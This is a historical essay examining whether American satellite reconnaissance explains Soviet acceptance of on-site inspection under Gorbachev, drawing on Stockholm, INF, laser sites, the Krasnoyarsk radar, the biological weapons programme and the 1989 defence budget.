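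Doronin was largely right about the limits of satellites. An officer could accept that satellites had already exposed silos and bases but still consider an inspector dangerous, because the inspector would meet soldiers and see inside buildings.

Major General Ustinov of the KGB concluded instead that better American sensors were a reason to keep secrets more carefully. In an interview with the newspaper *Trud* in October 1989, he gave numerous examples of what he said American technical intelligence was collecting. He demanded that industrial ministries, scientists and individual workers decide exactly what they needed to protect and follow the rules without exception. His position is also coherent, provided that the state still has secrets that more careful handling can protect.

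The navy's monthly journal, *Morskoy Sbornik*, went furthest. In the summer of 1990 a Colonel Nikolaev attacked Western visits to Soviet bases, newspaper articles about military morale, frank reporting on the loss of a nuclear submarine the year before, and even the greater freedom to travel and emigrate. All of these threatened to show foreigners and Soviet citizens how well or badly the armed forces worked, and few involved anything a satellite could photograph.

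The defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, argued the opposite in public. In December 1989 he called for "transparency" in military affairs, meaning as much openness as possible. Tsypkin doubted that the high command wanted this. The officers' warnings about espionage suggested to him that they would tolerate only as much glasnost as arms control required.

Before 1986, Soviet diplomats had used satellites as an argument against inspection. According to Kokeyev and Androsov, when European states first agreed to announce large manoeuvres, in 1975, the Soviet position was that each country could check on the others with its own national technical means, or not check at all, so there was no need to agree on anything more intrusive. Soviet officials thus used the same fact, that satellites could see a good deal, as a reason to refuse inspectors, to admit them and to hide things better, so a leader who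 believed premise 1 would still have had to decide how to act on it.

### The decision of summer 1986

The Stockholm talks were close to failure in the spring of 1986. In January, as part of his programme for abolishing nuclear weapons, Gorbachev had dropped the Soviet demand that a Stockholm agreement cover naval exercises. According to Kosaka, in *Overcoming the Second Cold War*, a study based on British, French and American archives, the Soviet military led the work on the January programme and wanted a plan bold enough to satisfy Gorbachev but so unrealistic that the West would reject it. This would explain why the general staff accepted on-site inspection in a plan that nobody expected to carry out, then fought inspection at Stockholm a few months later.

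Relations with Washington worsened in April, when the United States bombed Libya and Moscow cancelled a meeting of foreign ministers. By the end of May, the British ambassador in Stockholm was reporting that most diplomats rated the chance of an agreement at 50 per cent or less.

| Date in 1986 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June | British officials draft a compromise that would give ground on inspection |
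| 25 June | West Germany hands Britain its own draft, which strengthens the rules for observers in place of inspection |
| 26 June | Gorbachev backs inspection in the Politburo |
| Mid-July | The British and West German ambassadors give the Soviet ambassador a joint package that NATO has endorsed |
| 19 August | Grinevsky announces that the Soviet Union could accept inspection |
| 29 August | Akhromeyev speaks in Stockholm |
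| 8 September | Soviet delegates confirm that Grinevsky and his military adviser have gone back to Moscow for consultations |
| 22 September | The conference reaches agreement |

Oleg Grinevsky, the Soviet ambassador to the talks, attended the Politburo meeting on 26 June, which was highly unusual for a diplomat of his rank. Marshal Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, opposed on-site inspection. Gorbachev sided with Grinevsky, and Soviet diplomats then began to hint that they would accept inspections. After Grinevsky publicly announced the policy in August, Akhromeyev travelled to Stockholm to confirm it, although he had argued against it two months earlier.

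Hotta's *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference* (2021) attributes the decision to Gorbachev, Shevardnadze and Grinevsky, who together overcame opposition from the KGB and the military. Shevardnadze, who had no diplomatic experience when he replaced Gromyko in July 1985, relied more on his officials' opinions than Gromyko had and gave negotiators more freedom, which mattered a good deal at Stockholm. Hotta describes a quiet war between the foreign ministry and the general staff, in which the Soviet position was often improvised. He also finds that the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986 was not the decisive reason for the agreement.

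The Soviet delegation kept bargaining over access after accepting it in principle. It wanted to limit how many inspections each country had to receive, which favoured the Warsaw Pact because it had only seven members to NATO's sixteen. The two sides settled on three a year after also discussing one or two. The Soviet side also insisted that the host country supply the aircraft, so that inspectors could not use their own for spying. West German diplomats got round this with a deliberately vague sentence that left the choice of aircraft to mutual agreement. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Recalls Top Negotiators From Stockholm Security Talks* reports that Grinevsky and General Viktor Tatarnikov flew home for urgent consultations 11 days before the talks were due to end. Western diplomats expected them to return with permission to make the last concessions.

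Moscow's concern about who owned the aircraft was partly ordinary haggling, and may have been partly meant to placate the generals. But it suggests that Moscow saw inspection as a risk it could limit, rather than as a harmless visit to places the Americans already knew. A government that believed it had nothing left to hide would have had little reason to worry about ownership.

Neither Kosaka's account of the June meeting nor Hotta's summary of his findings includes a remark by Gorbachev, Shevardnadze or anyone else that satellites had already revealed everything. Kosaka connects Gorbachev's support for inspection with the new thinking, particularly the idea that political agreements protected the country better than preparations for a hypothetical and very unlikely war. That belief about the danger of war makes secrecy less important, but for a different reason from the one in premise 4.

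The foreign ministry's later explanation of the Stockholm decision does not use the argument either. Kokeyev and Androsov, who relied on it heavily when discussing openness in general, attribute the change mainly to a new view of what confidence-building was for. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union had wanted political declarations, such as a promise not to use force, which inspectors cannot check. Once it began to want measures with military importance, such as advance notice of manoeuvres, it recognised that they would be meaningless unless states could verify them. It also had to give up its old principle that only actual disarmament could justify inspection.

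A Soviet leader may have remarked on satellites even though these accounts record no such remark. *V Politbyuro TsK KPSS* (Chernyaev, Veber and Medvedev, 2007), published in Russian, collects notes that three of Gorbachev's associates, Anatoly Chernyaev, Vadim Medvedev and Georgy Shakhnazarov, took at Politburo meetings. Chernyaev explains in the preface that the notes are not verbatim and usually leave out part of a meeting's agenda. He also concedes that the note-takers may have missed remarks whose importance they did not recognise, which could easily include a passing comment about satellites. The editors also wanted to defend Gorbachev's reforms against what they regarded as myths and slander.

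The evidence is better for a related belief at the time of the INF Treaty. Memoirs and Politburo accounts suggest that political leaders had stopped taking the military's objections at face value. If so, they had concluded that many Soviet secrets were not worth keeping because they protected the generals from embarrassment, not because the Americans had already discovered them.

The military was also less able to resist by the time Moscow negotiated the details of that treaty. In late May 1987 a young West German landed a light aircraft on Red Square, and Gorbachev dismissed the defence minister within days. That same week, the leaders of the Warsaw Pact publicly endorsed intrusive inspection for future nuclear and conventional agreements. The flight helped Gorbachev overrule the officers who objected, though it did not cause the endorsement, which the leaders must have prepared beforehand.

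### Two problems of timing

American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since August 1960, so they cannot by themselves explain a change of policy in 1986. If exposure had been enough, Moscow should have admitted inspectors after one of the earlier periods when exposure increased most. It did not do so in the 1960s, when Corona and Gambit found its missile silos, or after 1972, when it promised in SALT I not to interfere with the satellites. Nor did it do so at the end of the 1970s, when the Americans had the pictures they needed to fix the position of any Soviet target. It made only small exceptions to its refusal of inspectors, such as the 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, whose observers were there to check underground blasts that satellites could not measure.

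The short-term trend also counts against the argument, since the United States had fewer reconnaissance satellites working in the summer of 1986 than two years earlier. No change in the satellites explains why Soviet policy would change in 1986.

Perhaps Soviet leaders were slow to notice that their secrets had lost value. Gromyko became foreign minister in 1957, before there were any satellites, and held the post until 1985. He and his colleagues could have gone on defending those secrets until younger men reconsidered the policy. This is plausible, but it would mean that the shift was mostly due to the change of leaders rather than to satellites.

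The other problem is that most public statements of the argument came after the decision. Rubanov's article appeared more than two years after the Politburo meeting, and Kokeyev and Androsov's book four years after it. Officials who have to defend a concession naturally look for reasons to think they gave up little, whether or not anyone had thought of those reasons at the time. By 1988 Soviet diplomats had to defend two such concessions, Stockholm and the INF Treaty, against officers who thought the concessions had gone too far.

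The articles' late dates do not count heavily against premise 5, however, because nobody could have published the argument sooner. Military censors had to approve everything that the official press printed about the armed forces, and an attack on the "cult of secrecy" by a KGB employee would have been unthinkable in 1985. Even if every member of the Politburo had privately accepted the argument in 1986, the first articles would probably still have appeared in about 1988. Because of their dates, though, the articles cannot be used to support the premise either.

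In November 1985, seven months before the Politburo meeting, Gorbachev sent Politburo members a memorandum that called for more objective information on all subjects and more room for public criticism. The memorandum shows that he was already unhappy with secrecy. But he was concerned with what Soviet citizens and officials could find out about their own country, so it is not evidence that he had any opinion about American satellites.

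### Other reasons to accept inspectors

Gorbachev had economic reasons to want better relations with the West. In April 1985, a month after he took office, he told the party's Central Committee that unfavourable economic trends had grown stronger in recent years. In December 1990, defending his record, he recalled that the country had been sliding into an abyss and that its material and labour resources had been close to exhaustion. Chernyaev and colleagues print both remarks. Tsypkin thinks Gorbachev had learned from the détente of the 1970s that Western governments would not sustain close economic cooperation while Soviet forces looked so threatening.

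Economic strain does not explain why Moscow gave way on inspection in particular. The Stockholm agreement removed no soldiers or tanks, so it saved the Soviet Union almost no money. The strain was also not new in 1986, since the CIA had been reporting on the declining Soviet economy for a decade. Economic strain gave Gorbachev a reason to want agreements with the West, but the terms depended on what the West would accept.

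The United States insisted on inspection. On the day of Grinevsky's announcement, a State Department spokesman repeated that any agreement at Stockholm must include it, according to the Los Angeles Times. Gorbachev may have accepted inspectors because he could not get a treaty without them, regardless of what he thought about satellites. This simple explanation also fits the INF Treaty. Tsypkin, too, describes less military secrecy as a precondition for Gorbachev's successes in foreign policy.

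The timing of the negotiations complicates this explanation. In June 1986 the British and West German governments were preparing to compromise on inspection because they feared that the talks would otherwise fail. In mid-July they gave the Soviet ambassador a joint package, endorsed by NATO, that according to Kosaka did not provide for on-site inspection. A month later the Soviet Union accepted inspection anyway. If Gorbachev had regarded inspection purely as a concession needed to reach an agreement, he had a good opportunity in July to try to concede less.

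Gorbachev may have doubted that the Americans would sign such a deal. In May, at an East-West meeting in Berne on contacts between people on the two sides, they had vetoed a compromise at the last minute. The British and West Germans so feared another veto that the British foreign secretary went to Washington in September to argue against one. Gorbachev had also made his choice on 26 June, before he could have seen the European package. He may also have been thinking of other negotiations. One Western diplomat remarked in August that the Soviet concession could be meant to help those talks along, and Gorbachev wanted agreements on nuclear weapons far more than he wanted notice of manoeuvres. It is therefore still plausible that he made the concession to get agreements, but based on what he thought Washington would demand over several years rather than as a simple exchange at Stockholm.

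This explanation also has the same timing problem as the one based on satellites. Western governments had been demanding inspection since the 1950s, and earlier Soviet leaders had refused it.

The leadership had changed. On the night of the agreement, Grinevsky told reporters that it would never have happened without the new leaders in Moscow. He worked for them and owed his success to Gorbachev's support, so he had good reason to give them generous credit. But the course of the talks supports his claim. The Los Angeles Times (1986) described the first 15 months, under Andropov and Chernenko, as a total blank, and reported no real movement until Gorbachev had been in power for about a year.

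That year's delay suggests that Gorbachev did not come into office convinced that secrecy was worthless, since he could have accepted inspection at Stockholm in 1985. Hotta finds that he began with a general wish to improve relations and no concrete plan. Soviet diplomacy changed little even after the declaration of January 1986. Gorbachev's convictions were vague enough to fit either policy on inspection, and it took a specific request from an ambassador, a sympathetic foreign minister and an approaching deadline to produce a decision.

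Scientific cooperation also made Soviet nuclear testing more open to outsiders. Americans working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private environmental group, made an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences in May 1986, and in July they set up a seismic station near the Soviet nuclear test range at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. Kokeyev and Androsov write that the equipment let American scientists check on site that the Soviet Union was observing its moratorium on nuclear tests. Gorbachev was trying to persuade the United States to join the moratorium, and the American instruments were a good answer to the objection that nobody could trust a Soviet promise to stop testing.

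The station was not yet running on 26 June, so its results could not have reassured the Politburo. The May agreement is more significant because it shows that the leadership was willing to have foreigners with measuring equipment near one of its most sensitive sites before it made up its mind about Stockholm. But the scientists needed official permission, so the station may be another effect of the new leaders' attitude rather than a cause of it.

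The scientists' case for openness also did not depend on premise 1. The Americans went to Kazakhstan because they could not monitor small underground explosions well enough from outside. They offered the Soviet Union a way to prove something its rivals did not know.

### Whether satellites made the decision affordable

Defenders of the argument can answer the first timing problem by giving satellites a smaller role. On this account, satellites gradually reduced what the Soviet Union would lose by being open, but policy did not change until a leader came to power who wanted the benefits of openness. The timing of the decision then depended on the leader, though he could make it only because of the satellites.

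Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leadership accepts inspectors when it values good relations with the West more than it fears the harm from what the inspectors would discover. Without foreign satellites, inspectors would discover a great deal and the harm would be 70, but the satellites reduce it to 35. The old leadership values good relations at 20 and the new one at 50, so only the new leadership accepts inspectors, and it would refuse them if there were no satellites.

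| Leadership | Harm of 70, without satellites | Harm of 35, with satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Old, benefit of 20 | Refuses | Refuses |
| New, benefit of 50 | Refuses | Accepts |

In this example, neither satellites nor a new leader would be enough alone. Because the satellites had been there for decades, a historian who looked only at the dates would wrongly give the leader all the credit.

The result depends on the numbers, though. If the new leadership valued good relations at 80, it would have accepted inspectors even without satellites, so satellites would not explain its decision. If satellites had reduced the harm only from 70 to 60, they would have changed the decision only if the benefit was between those figures. Showing that satellites mattered in 1986 would require evidence that Gorbachev would have refused inspectors if inspections could have revealed more. His support for Grinevsky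 against Akhromeyev shows that he thought the benefit was greater than the harm, but not how large he thought either was.

Some evidence fits the account. The Stockholm agreement allowed only three inspections a year in a very large country, so inspections could do only limited harm. Soviet leaders also had long experience of American satellites, which had not led to the disarming attack their predecessors feared in 1955. When the Soviet armed forces later opened some installations to visitors, they tended to choose ones that American intelligence already knew about.

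The general staff probably knew more than Soviet civilians did about what the Americans could see, so it should have been the first to notice that secrecy had lost military value. If knowing about the satellites had persuaded people to accept inspectors, the generals should have accepted them before the diplomats did. Instead, Akhromeyev opposed inspection in the Politburo, and officers were still warning against it in 1989 and 1990.

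Secrecy also protected the generals from criticism, so they were not neutral judges of the harm from giving it up. That may be why Gorbachev felt able to disregard them. But they had a reasonable military case too, because the Stockholm agreement and the INF Treaty both allowed foreigners to inspect things that were hard to observe by satellite. Gorbachev may well have thought that those secrets were worth less than the agreements, so his decision to give them up does not show that he believed the Americans already knew them.

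## What Moscow opened and what it kept secret

If the Soviet Union accepted inspectors because satellites had already exposed its secrets, it should have opened what satellites could see and kept hiding what they could not. Testing this prediction against Soviet conduct from 1986 to 1991 is useful for premises 4 and 5 because the known accounts of the Politburo's decision do not mention satellites.

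The table lists the main cases. Satellites could photograph almost all of these places, including the ones Moscow refused to open, so the table separates what satellite images could show of each place from what went on inside.

| Subject | What satellites could show | What Moscow did |
|---|---|---|
| INF missile bases | Location and layout | Admitted inspectors from July 1988 |
| Command centre for SS-11 missiles | Location | Showed it to Americans in 1989 |
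| Aircraft carrier *Tbilisi* | Hull and deck | Described it to Americans in 1989 |
| Shipyard fitting out the *Tbilisi* | Work in the open | Refused a visit in 1989 |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Location and direction | Opened it in 1987, admitted the treaty violation in 1989 |
| Suspected laser site near Dushanbe | Buildings | Refused a visit in 1989 |
| Control of newer missiles | Very little | Refused to discuss it in 1989 |
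| Sary Shagan lasers | Buildings, not power | Refused a visit in 1987, allowed one in 1989 |
| Votkinsk missile plant | Activity, not output | Accepted permanent inspectors in 1988 |
| Warhead on the cruiser *Slava* | Nothing | Let Americans measure its radiation in 1989 |
| Defence budget | Nothing | Published an incomplete figure in 1989 |
| SS-23 missiles in Eastern Europe | Apparently not identified | Kept quiet about them |
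| Biological weapons | Buildings, not their purpose | Denied having any |

### Showing Americans what they already knew

In the summer of 1989 the Soviet armed forces let several groups of Americans into sites that no treaty required them to open. One group saw a command centre for the SS-11, an old intercontinental missile that the Soviet Union was retiring, and was surprised to find it only 20 feet underground. The officers would not discuss any other missile, and the visitors could not tell how many missiles the surrounding field held. Tsypkin compared what the visitors learned with what the Pentagon had already published, and suspected that they learned nothing new of importance except about launch procedures. Their hosts explained these at length because they wanted to show that nobody could launch a missile without authority.

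At the Sevastopol naval base, an admiral gave members of Congress some details of the *Tbilisi*, the first full-sized Soviet aircraft carrier. He reportedly said it would have catapults and conventional engines, and would probably carry Su-27 fighters. The Pentagon had predicted the catapults and the fighters in 1987, after watching activity at an airfield near the Black Sea. The ship, now called the *Admiral Kuznetsov*, has a ramp and no catapults, so either the admiral or the newspaper that reported his remarks wrongly confirmed the prediction of catapults. The Soviet side refused the delegation's request to see the shipyard at Nikolayev, where the carrier was fitting out and the navy built other large warships.

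Other disclosures also gave American intelligence little new information. The General Staff opened its restricted journal, *Voennaya Mysl*, to foreign subscribers, but American intelligence had been obtaining it for years. Journalists visited a closed city that made plutonium, but its reactors were about to shut down and its technology was no secret in the United States. Soviet citizens may have benefited most from published military data. By 1988, when the General Staff promised to release figures on the strength and equipment of its forces, Soviet diplomats and journalists had long complained that they knew only what they read in Western publications, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Information Flow May Aid Gorbachev in Limiting Military*.

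Vladimir Lapygin, a missile guidance designer who chaired the Soviet parliament's defence committee, came close to stating this pattern as a policy. He blamed "primitive spymania" for the secrecy about the location of bases and factories that the whole world knew about, but strongly defended secrecy about new weapons and technologies.

Tsypkin concluded from these visits that the Soviet Union allowed access when Western intelligence already knew much about the subject or soon would, when disclosure served Soviet interests (for example, by deflating Western estimates), or when a visit could not settle anything new. Almost any visit meets one of these conditions, so the refusals are better evidence of what Moscow was guarding.

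Moscow's refusal to let Americans see a mountain site near Dushanbe, in Central Asia, puzzled Tsypkin. The United States suspected that the site housed a powerful laser, while Moscow insisted that its purpose was peaceful. Later accounts generally identify it as Okno, a station that tracks satellites with telescopes. If they are right, a visit would have corrected an American overestimate of the site.

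### The refusal of February 1987

Soviet officials had privately considered a similar case two years earlier. Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, wanted to show foreigners the lasers at Sary Shagan, which the Pentagon described as a threat to American satellites. On 7 February 1987 he proposed that Gorbachev announce the invitation in a speech. The party's Central Committee rejected the idea five days later. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) recounts the rejection using the papers of Vitaly Kataev, an official in the committee's defence department.

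The staff paper on the proposal, *Reference Note On the proposal of comrade Y. P. Velikhov* (National Security Archive), is the clearest evidence of how officials applied the argument from satellites. It accepts premise 1, stating that American reconnaissance from space could identify the lasers and their capabilities without much difficulty. It therefore concludes that the Pentagon's claims must be deliberate provocation rather than honest mistakes, and so rejects premise 2. On that view, a visit would not correct the Pentagon's claims, because the Pentagon already knew the truth.

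The staff also objected that the equipment dated from the early 1970s and that one device looked like "a museum item". Foreigners knew Soviet laser research was advanced, so they would conclude either that the country was extremely backward or that it was hiding its modern equipment. Foreign visitors would also pass air defence and anti-missile systems on the way to the lasers. The staff's main objection was that the Soviet Union had no reason to prove it lacked a weapon against the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's programme for shooting down missiles. They saw some value in leaving the Americans unsure.

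The staff probably overrated the satellites, which could not measure a laser's power through a roof. But the argument depends on what Soviet officials believed, and these officials refused to open the site even though they believed the Americans already knew the secret. Moscow reversed the decision in July 1989, although the equipment had only become older and satellites could reveal no more than before.

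Velikhov succeeded sooner with the Krasnoyarsk radar. In September 1987 he took members of Congress, journalists and scientists there, and they left with more than 1,000 photographs and an hour of video. Satellites had already shown the legally important facts, the radar's location deep inside the country and the direction it faced. By June 1986 the CIA had worked out that the radar was meant to close a gap in the early-warning network, and that the Soviet Union had put it in the wrong place to save money. Kataev had acknowledged the treaty violation in an internal memorandum in December 1986. Opening the site therefore revealed little that was new, but Moscow denied the violation for two more years. In November 1987 the ministers in charge of arms control still hoped to win American concessions in return for doing something about the radar.

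### The biological weapons programme

Satellites could not expose the largest secret that Moscow kept during these years, its biological weapons programme. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. It had no provision for inspectors because, according to Leitenberg (2014) in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the United States and the Soviet Union had removed the one in the British draft. Leitenberg, who wrote a history of the programme with Raymond Zilinskas, found that the Central Committee approved a huge expansion at the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the convention.

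The expanded programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, and a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. Seven or eight factories were kept ready for a major war and could together have begun producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of receiving the order. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them. The delivery systems depended on aircraft that could not reach the continental United States, so the likely targets were in Europe and China.

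Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian enterprise. Wright (2001) reported in *Vladimir Pasechnik* that it employed several thousand scientists and technicians, who worked on diseases such as plague, anthrax and smallpox. From above, its laboratories and factories looked like other pharmaceutical laboratories and factories. A tank for growing anthrax also looks much like one for making vaccines, so even a visitor might not know what it was for.

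Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons program long before they had proof. The first reports of a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk came from a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt with links to Soviet émigrés, according to the National Security Archive. A military biological facility stood just upwind of the affected district, but the Soviet government blamed natural causes such as tainted meat. In 1986, the Pentagon published its suspicions in the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*. A declassified CIA assessment noted evidence of Soviet testing but could not firmly connect the tests to the new agents that analysts thought the Soviets were developing.

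The outside world did not learn the full size of the Soviet bioweapons programme until senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Western governments had underestimated the programme because it was secret, so premise 2 fails here. A full and honest declaration in 1986 would have made the Soviet Union look much more dangerous.

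Gorbachev's policy of openness did not extend to biological weapons. In November 1986 the Central Committee adopted a resolution to make Soviet military activity more open. In the same month, according to Leitenberg, the Politburo began to discuss biological weapons under the name "Special Problems". The proposal was to destroy the stockpiles but keep the rest of the programme. The destruction apparently did not begin until late 1989. Soviet officials sometimes presented their cover story about the Sverdlovsk outbreak as openness. In April 1988 three senior health officials gave talks on the outbreak in the United States, according to a US State Department cable (1988).

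In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the main Soviet biological weapons institutes, defected to Britain. Moscow knew how much he could reveal, and its officials argued over how to respond. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) follows the dispute through Kataev's papers. On 5 January 1990 the foreign ministry suggested telling the West that the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation, and exchanging some information on biological weapons with the United States. Five days later the defence minister, Yazov, objected that an exchange would contradict all earlier Soviet statements that the country had never had such weapons. The foreign ministry withdrew the passage proposing the exchange the next day.

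The British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest on 14 May. Leitenberg dates it to mid-March, but Kataev's papers contain a Soviet note of the meeting and a letter about the programme that Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, sent to Gorbachev on 15 May. Zaikov's account was highly selective. Hoffman finds Gorbachev's role before that date unclear, while Leitenberg is certain from Politburo documents that Gorbachev knew of the illegal programme when he denied it to Western leaders. British and American officials raised the subject with Gorbachev and Shevardnadze up to fifteen times by July 1991, without success.

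On 1 August 1990, Shevardnadze answered the American secretary of state, James Baker, with a prepared text, *Biological weapons*, which said, "We have no biological weapons." He also offered visits to any site on the American list and invited American scientists to work there. The offer was bold for a government with so much to hide, though Moscow could hope that visitors would see only equipment with a plausible civilian use. The visits, which began in January 1991 after long negotiations, revealed a danger that satellites had missed and left Western experts more suspicious than before.

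Russia admitted the programme in 1992, under American pressure. That August the British and American foreign ministers wrote privately to their Russian counterpart that they were still very concerned, according to The Spectator (1993). President Boris Yeltsin had promised to close the programme and dismiss the officials who ran it, but according to Leitenberg he did neither. The three main military laboratories were still closed to foreigners in 2014.

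Moscow hid its biological weapons, but this is weak evidence for the argument from satellites, because any government would want to hide a serious treaty breach. The Krasnoyarsk radar is a better comparison because it was also illegal. Satellites could see the radar, and Moscow let Americans photograph it in 1987 and admitted the violation in 1989. Satellites could not identify the biological weapons, and Moscow denied having them until 1992. The comparison is imperfect, because an unfinished radar was much less shameful than a stock of anthrax, but it suggests that visibility affected what Moscow disclosed.

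Tsypkin describes a similar contrast at Chernobyl. Soviet leaders first tried to hide the reactor explosion, but satellites and other sensors revealed it. Outsiders could not detect how badly radiation had contaminated parts of Belorussia, Ukraine and Russia, and the authorities concealed this for three years. They were still classifying radiation data in 1989. They were hiding the contamination mainly from their own citizens, so the case has little to do with military secrecy.

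Events after Pasechnik's defection show that a secret can keep some of its value after a rival has learned it, which counts against the argument's assumption that a state will then be willing to give it up. By the end of 1989 Britain and the United States knew a great deal about the programme, but Moscow still denied it to them. An admission would have confirmed a crime that the two governments had so far raised only in private, and it would have exposed years of official lies.

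After President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, American agencies for a time fed Moscow false reports that it was continuing in secret. The reports may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book. But after interviewing Soviet officials and scientists, Leitenberg concluded that the deception did not affect the decision to expand the Soviet programme.

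### The missing SS-23s

The SS-23 missiles discovered in Eastern Europe in 1990 were a smaller secret. The Soviet Union declared and destroyed 239 of its own SS-23s under the INF Treaty, but did not mention those it had already given to its allies. The missiles travelled on trucks and could be kept in garages, and American intelligence had apparently failed to identify them.

Moscow maintained that the missiles belonged to its allies and were not covered by the treaty, which may have been legally correct. But while declaring its own missiles in detail, it had kept quiet about weapons that satellites had missed.

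### The defence budget of 1989

Satellites cannot photograph a budget, yet Moscow spent two and a half years deciding what to publish about its military spending. This suggests that it was not opening only what satellites could see. The Hoover Institution's account of the dispute also draws on Kataev's papers. When Oleg Belyakov, the party official responsible for the defence industry, explained the purpose of the November 1986 resolution on openness, he reported the foreign ministry's view that more information would let Soviet diplomats go on the offensive and would prevent hostile speculation.

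This is close to premises 2 and 3, and it came only five months after Gorbachev backed inspection in the Politburo. It is better evidence of official thinking in 1986 than the articles published two years later. But the ministry was thinking about debates in international forums, and Belyakov's comments, as the Hoover Institution reports them, do not mention satellites.

The published budget of about 20 billion roubles was plainly false, but officials disagreed about what should replace it. In April 1987 Belyakov suggested inventing a figure that would include the 20 billion and be "not worse", as a share of the economy, than what Western countries spent. Marshal Akhromeyev feared that the true figure would be too low for anyone to believe, and that the Soviet claim to military equality with the United States would then look like a bluff. He also worried that foreign customers would discover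 how cheaply the Soviet Union made the weapons it sold them. He saw some use in the myth of enormous military spending, because it gave Soviet citizens an excuse for their low standard of living.

In the summer of 1987 seven senior officials proposed waiting two or three years for Soviet price reform. The reform never came, but on 30 May 1989 Gorbachev announced a defence budget of 77.3 billion roubles, or 8.4 per cent of national output. The figure satisfied both of Belyakov's conditions. The CIA thought the true total might be 130 to 160 billion, in which case Moscow had disclosed 48 to 59 per cent of it.

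In July 1990 a government official named some of the items left out of the budget figure, including reserve officer training in colleges and stocks kept for wartime mobilisation. Tsypkin suspected that the figure also omitted the cost of the leadership's nuclear bunkers. The parliamentary committee that was supposed to supervise the budget could not check the figure because it received no more detail than the public.

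It is unclear how much of the gap was deliberate. The economy was full of hidden subsidies, and the CIA suspected that even the government did not know the full cost. If the higher estimates are right, the Soviet Union was spending about 15 per cent of its output on defence, roughly what the CIA had said earlier in the decade. In that case, Akhromeyev was wrong to think the true figure surprisingly small, and Moscow had much less to gain from full disclosure than from partial disclosure.

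### Openness that satellites do not explain

The missile plant at Votkinsk is the clearest exception to the predicted pattern. Satellites could not count the missiles it produced, and it was still assembling the SS-25, a modern intercontinental weapon that the INF Treaty did not ban. The treaty exempted factories from the ordinary inspections of bases and depots, so American inspectors stayed at the gates and did not tour the assembly halls. But they could count the large missiles that came out, a number American intelligence had previously had to estimate.

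Tsypkin thought this access was less dramatic than it looked. Some defence factories were converting to civilian work and would become less secret anyway. The inspections were to last 13 years, and he noted that the *Tbilisi* had taken 13 years to get from the decision to build it to its first trials. If other weapons took as long, one whose design began in 1988 would reach the factory about when the inspectors left. This helps explain why Moscow could tolerate the arrangement for future weapons. It gave up its secrecy about the SS-25 as part of a bargain in which Soviet inspectors took up a matching post outside an American missile plant in Utah and the treaty rid Europe of American missiles that Soviet leaders feared.

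The Soviet navy also showed Americans a nuclear-armed cruise missile, hidden from satellites inside its launcher. On 5 July 1989 Velikhov brought a group led by Thomas Cochran, of the Natural Resources Defense Council, aboard the cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea to test whether radiation detectors could find the warhead while the missile was in its launcher. The crew opened the hatch, and the visitors photographed the missile's tip. Hoffman writes that the Soviet side had rehearsed the visit for weeks because it feared the Americans would learn too much about the warhead's design. Moscow had a reason to take the risk, since it wanted limits on cruise missiles at sea and Washington said that nobody could verify such limits.

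The other laboratory visits revealed less. At a branch of the Kurchatov Institute of Atomic Energy, Americans watched a gas laser blast a sheet of metal and judged it impressively powerful but of little direct military use, much as the Pentagon had implied in 1985. The institute's scientists would not discuss their work on other types of laser in detail. The truth about Sary Shagan was much less alarming than the Pentagon's guess, so the Soviet Union gained more by revealing it than by keeping it secret.

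Velikhov's 1986 agreement with Cochran allowed American seismic monitoring of the Semipalatinsk nuclear test range. To satisfy the Soviet military, it required the monitors to be switched off if Soviet testing resumed. The monitors could therefore help show that the Soviet Union was not testing, but they would never record a Soviet test on the range.

Showing a modern weapon did not necessarily reassure anyone. In August 1988 the American defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, boarded the new Blackjack bomber at an air base near Moscow. He said afterwards that he had seen no change in the structure of Soviet forces or the resources going into them, according to the Associated Press' *Carlucci inspects latest Soviet Blackjack bomber* (1988). The visit had no exaggerated fear to correct, because the bomber was a real strength.

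Velikhov told Cochran that Gorbachev had to approve most of the voluntary visits personally, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Laser Facility Seen As No Threat*. Cochran said the visits would have been unnecessary if the Soviet Union had published the kind of data the United States did. Gorbachev could authorise a tour much more easily than he could make the armed forces publish their data every year.

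### Whether military glasnost was a deception

Tsypkin concluded in December 1990 that military glasnost was not a strategic deception, by which he meant a planned effort to shift the balance of power in Moscow's favour. He thought the leadership was too overwhelmed by events to have the strategy such a plan would need. He also thought it had learned from the Krasnoyarsk radar, because that deception had only encouraged the United States to pursue its own missile defences, in which the Soviet Union could not compete.

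Tsypkin found many smaller deceptions. Soldiers painted the grass before important visitors arrived, and in 1988 the defence ministry began to build "show" settlements with wood-panelled barracks and well-equipped gyms. He regarded most of this as habit. He also warned that a growing number of inspections could distract the West from places outside the agreements.

Tsypkin also expected the openness to stay narrow, and that view has held up well. His view of deception has held up less well, because the government kept secret much of what Pasechnik had revealed, and Tsypkin did not take it into account. The biological weapons programme was a large, deliberate deception that the leadership maintained throughout the years of openness. It required no new strategy, since officials only had to keep giving the same false answers. But nothing in the documents that Hoffman and Leitenberg describe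 suggests that Gorbachev opened missile bases to distract attention from the laboratories, and the openness about missiles appears to have been genuine.

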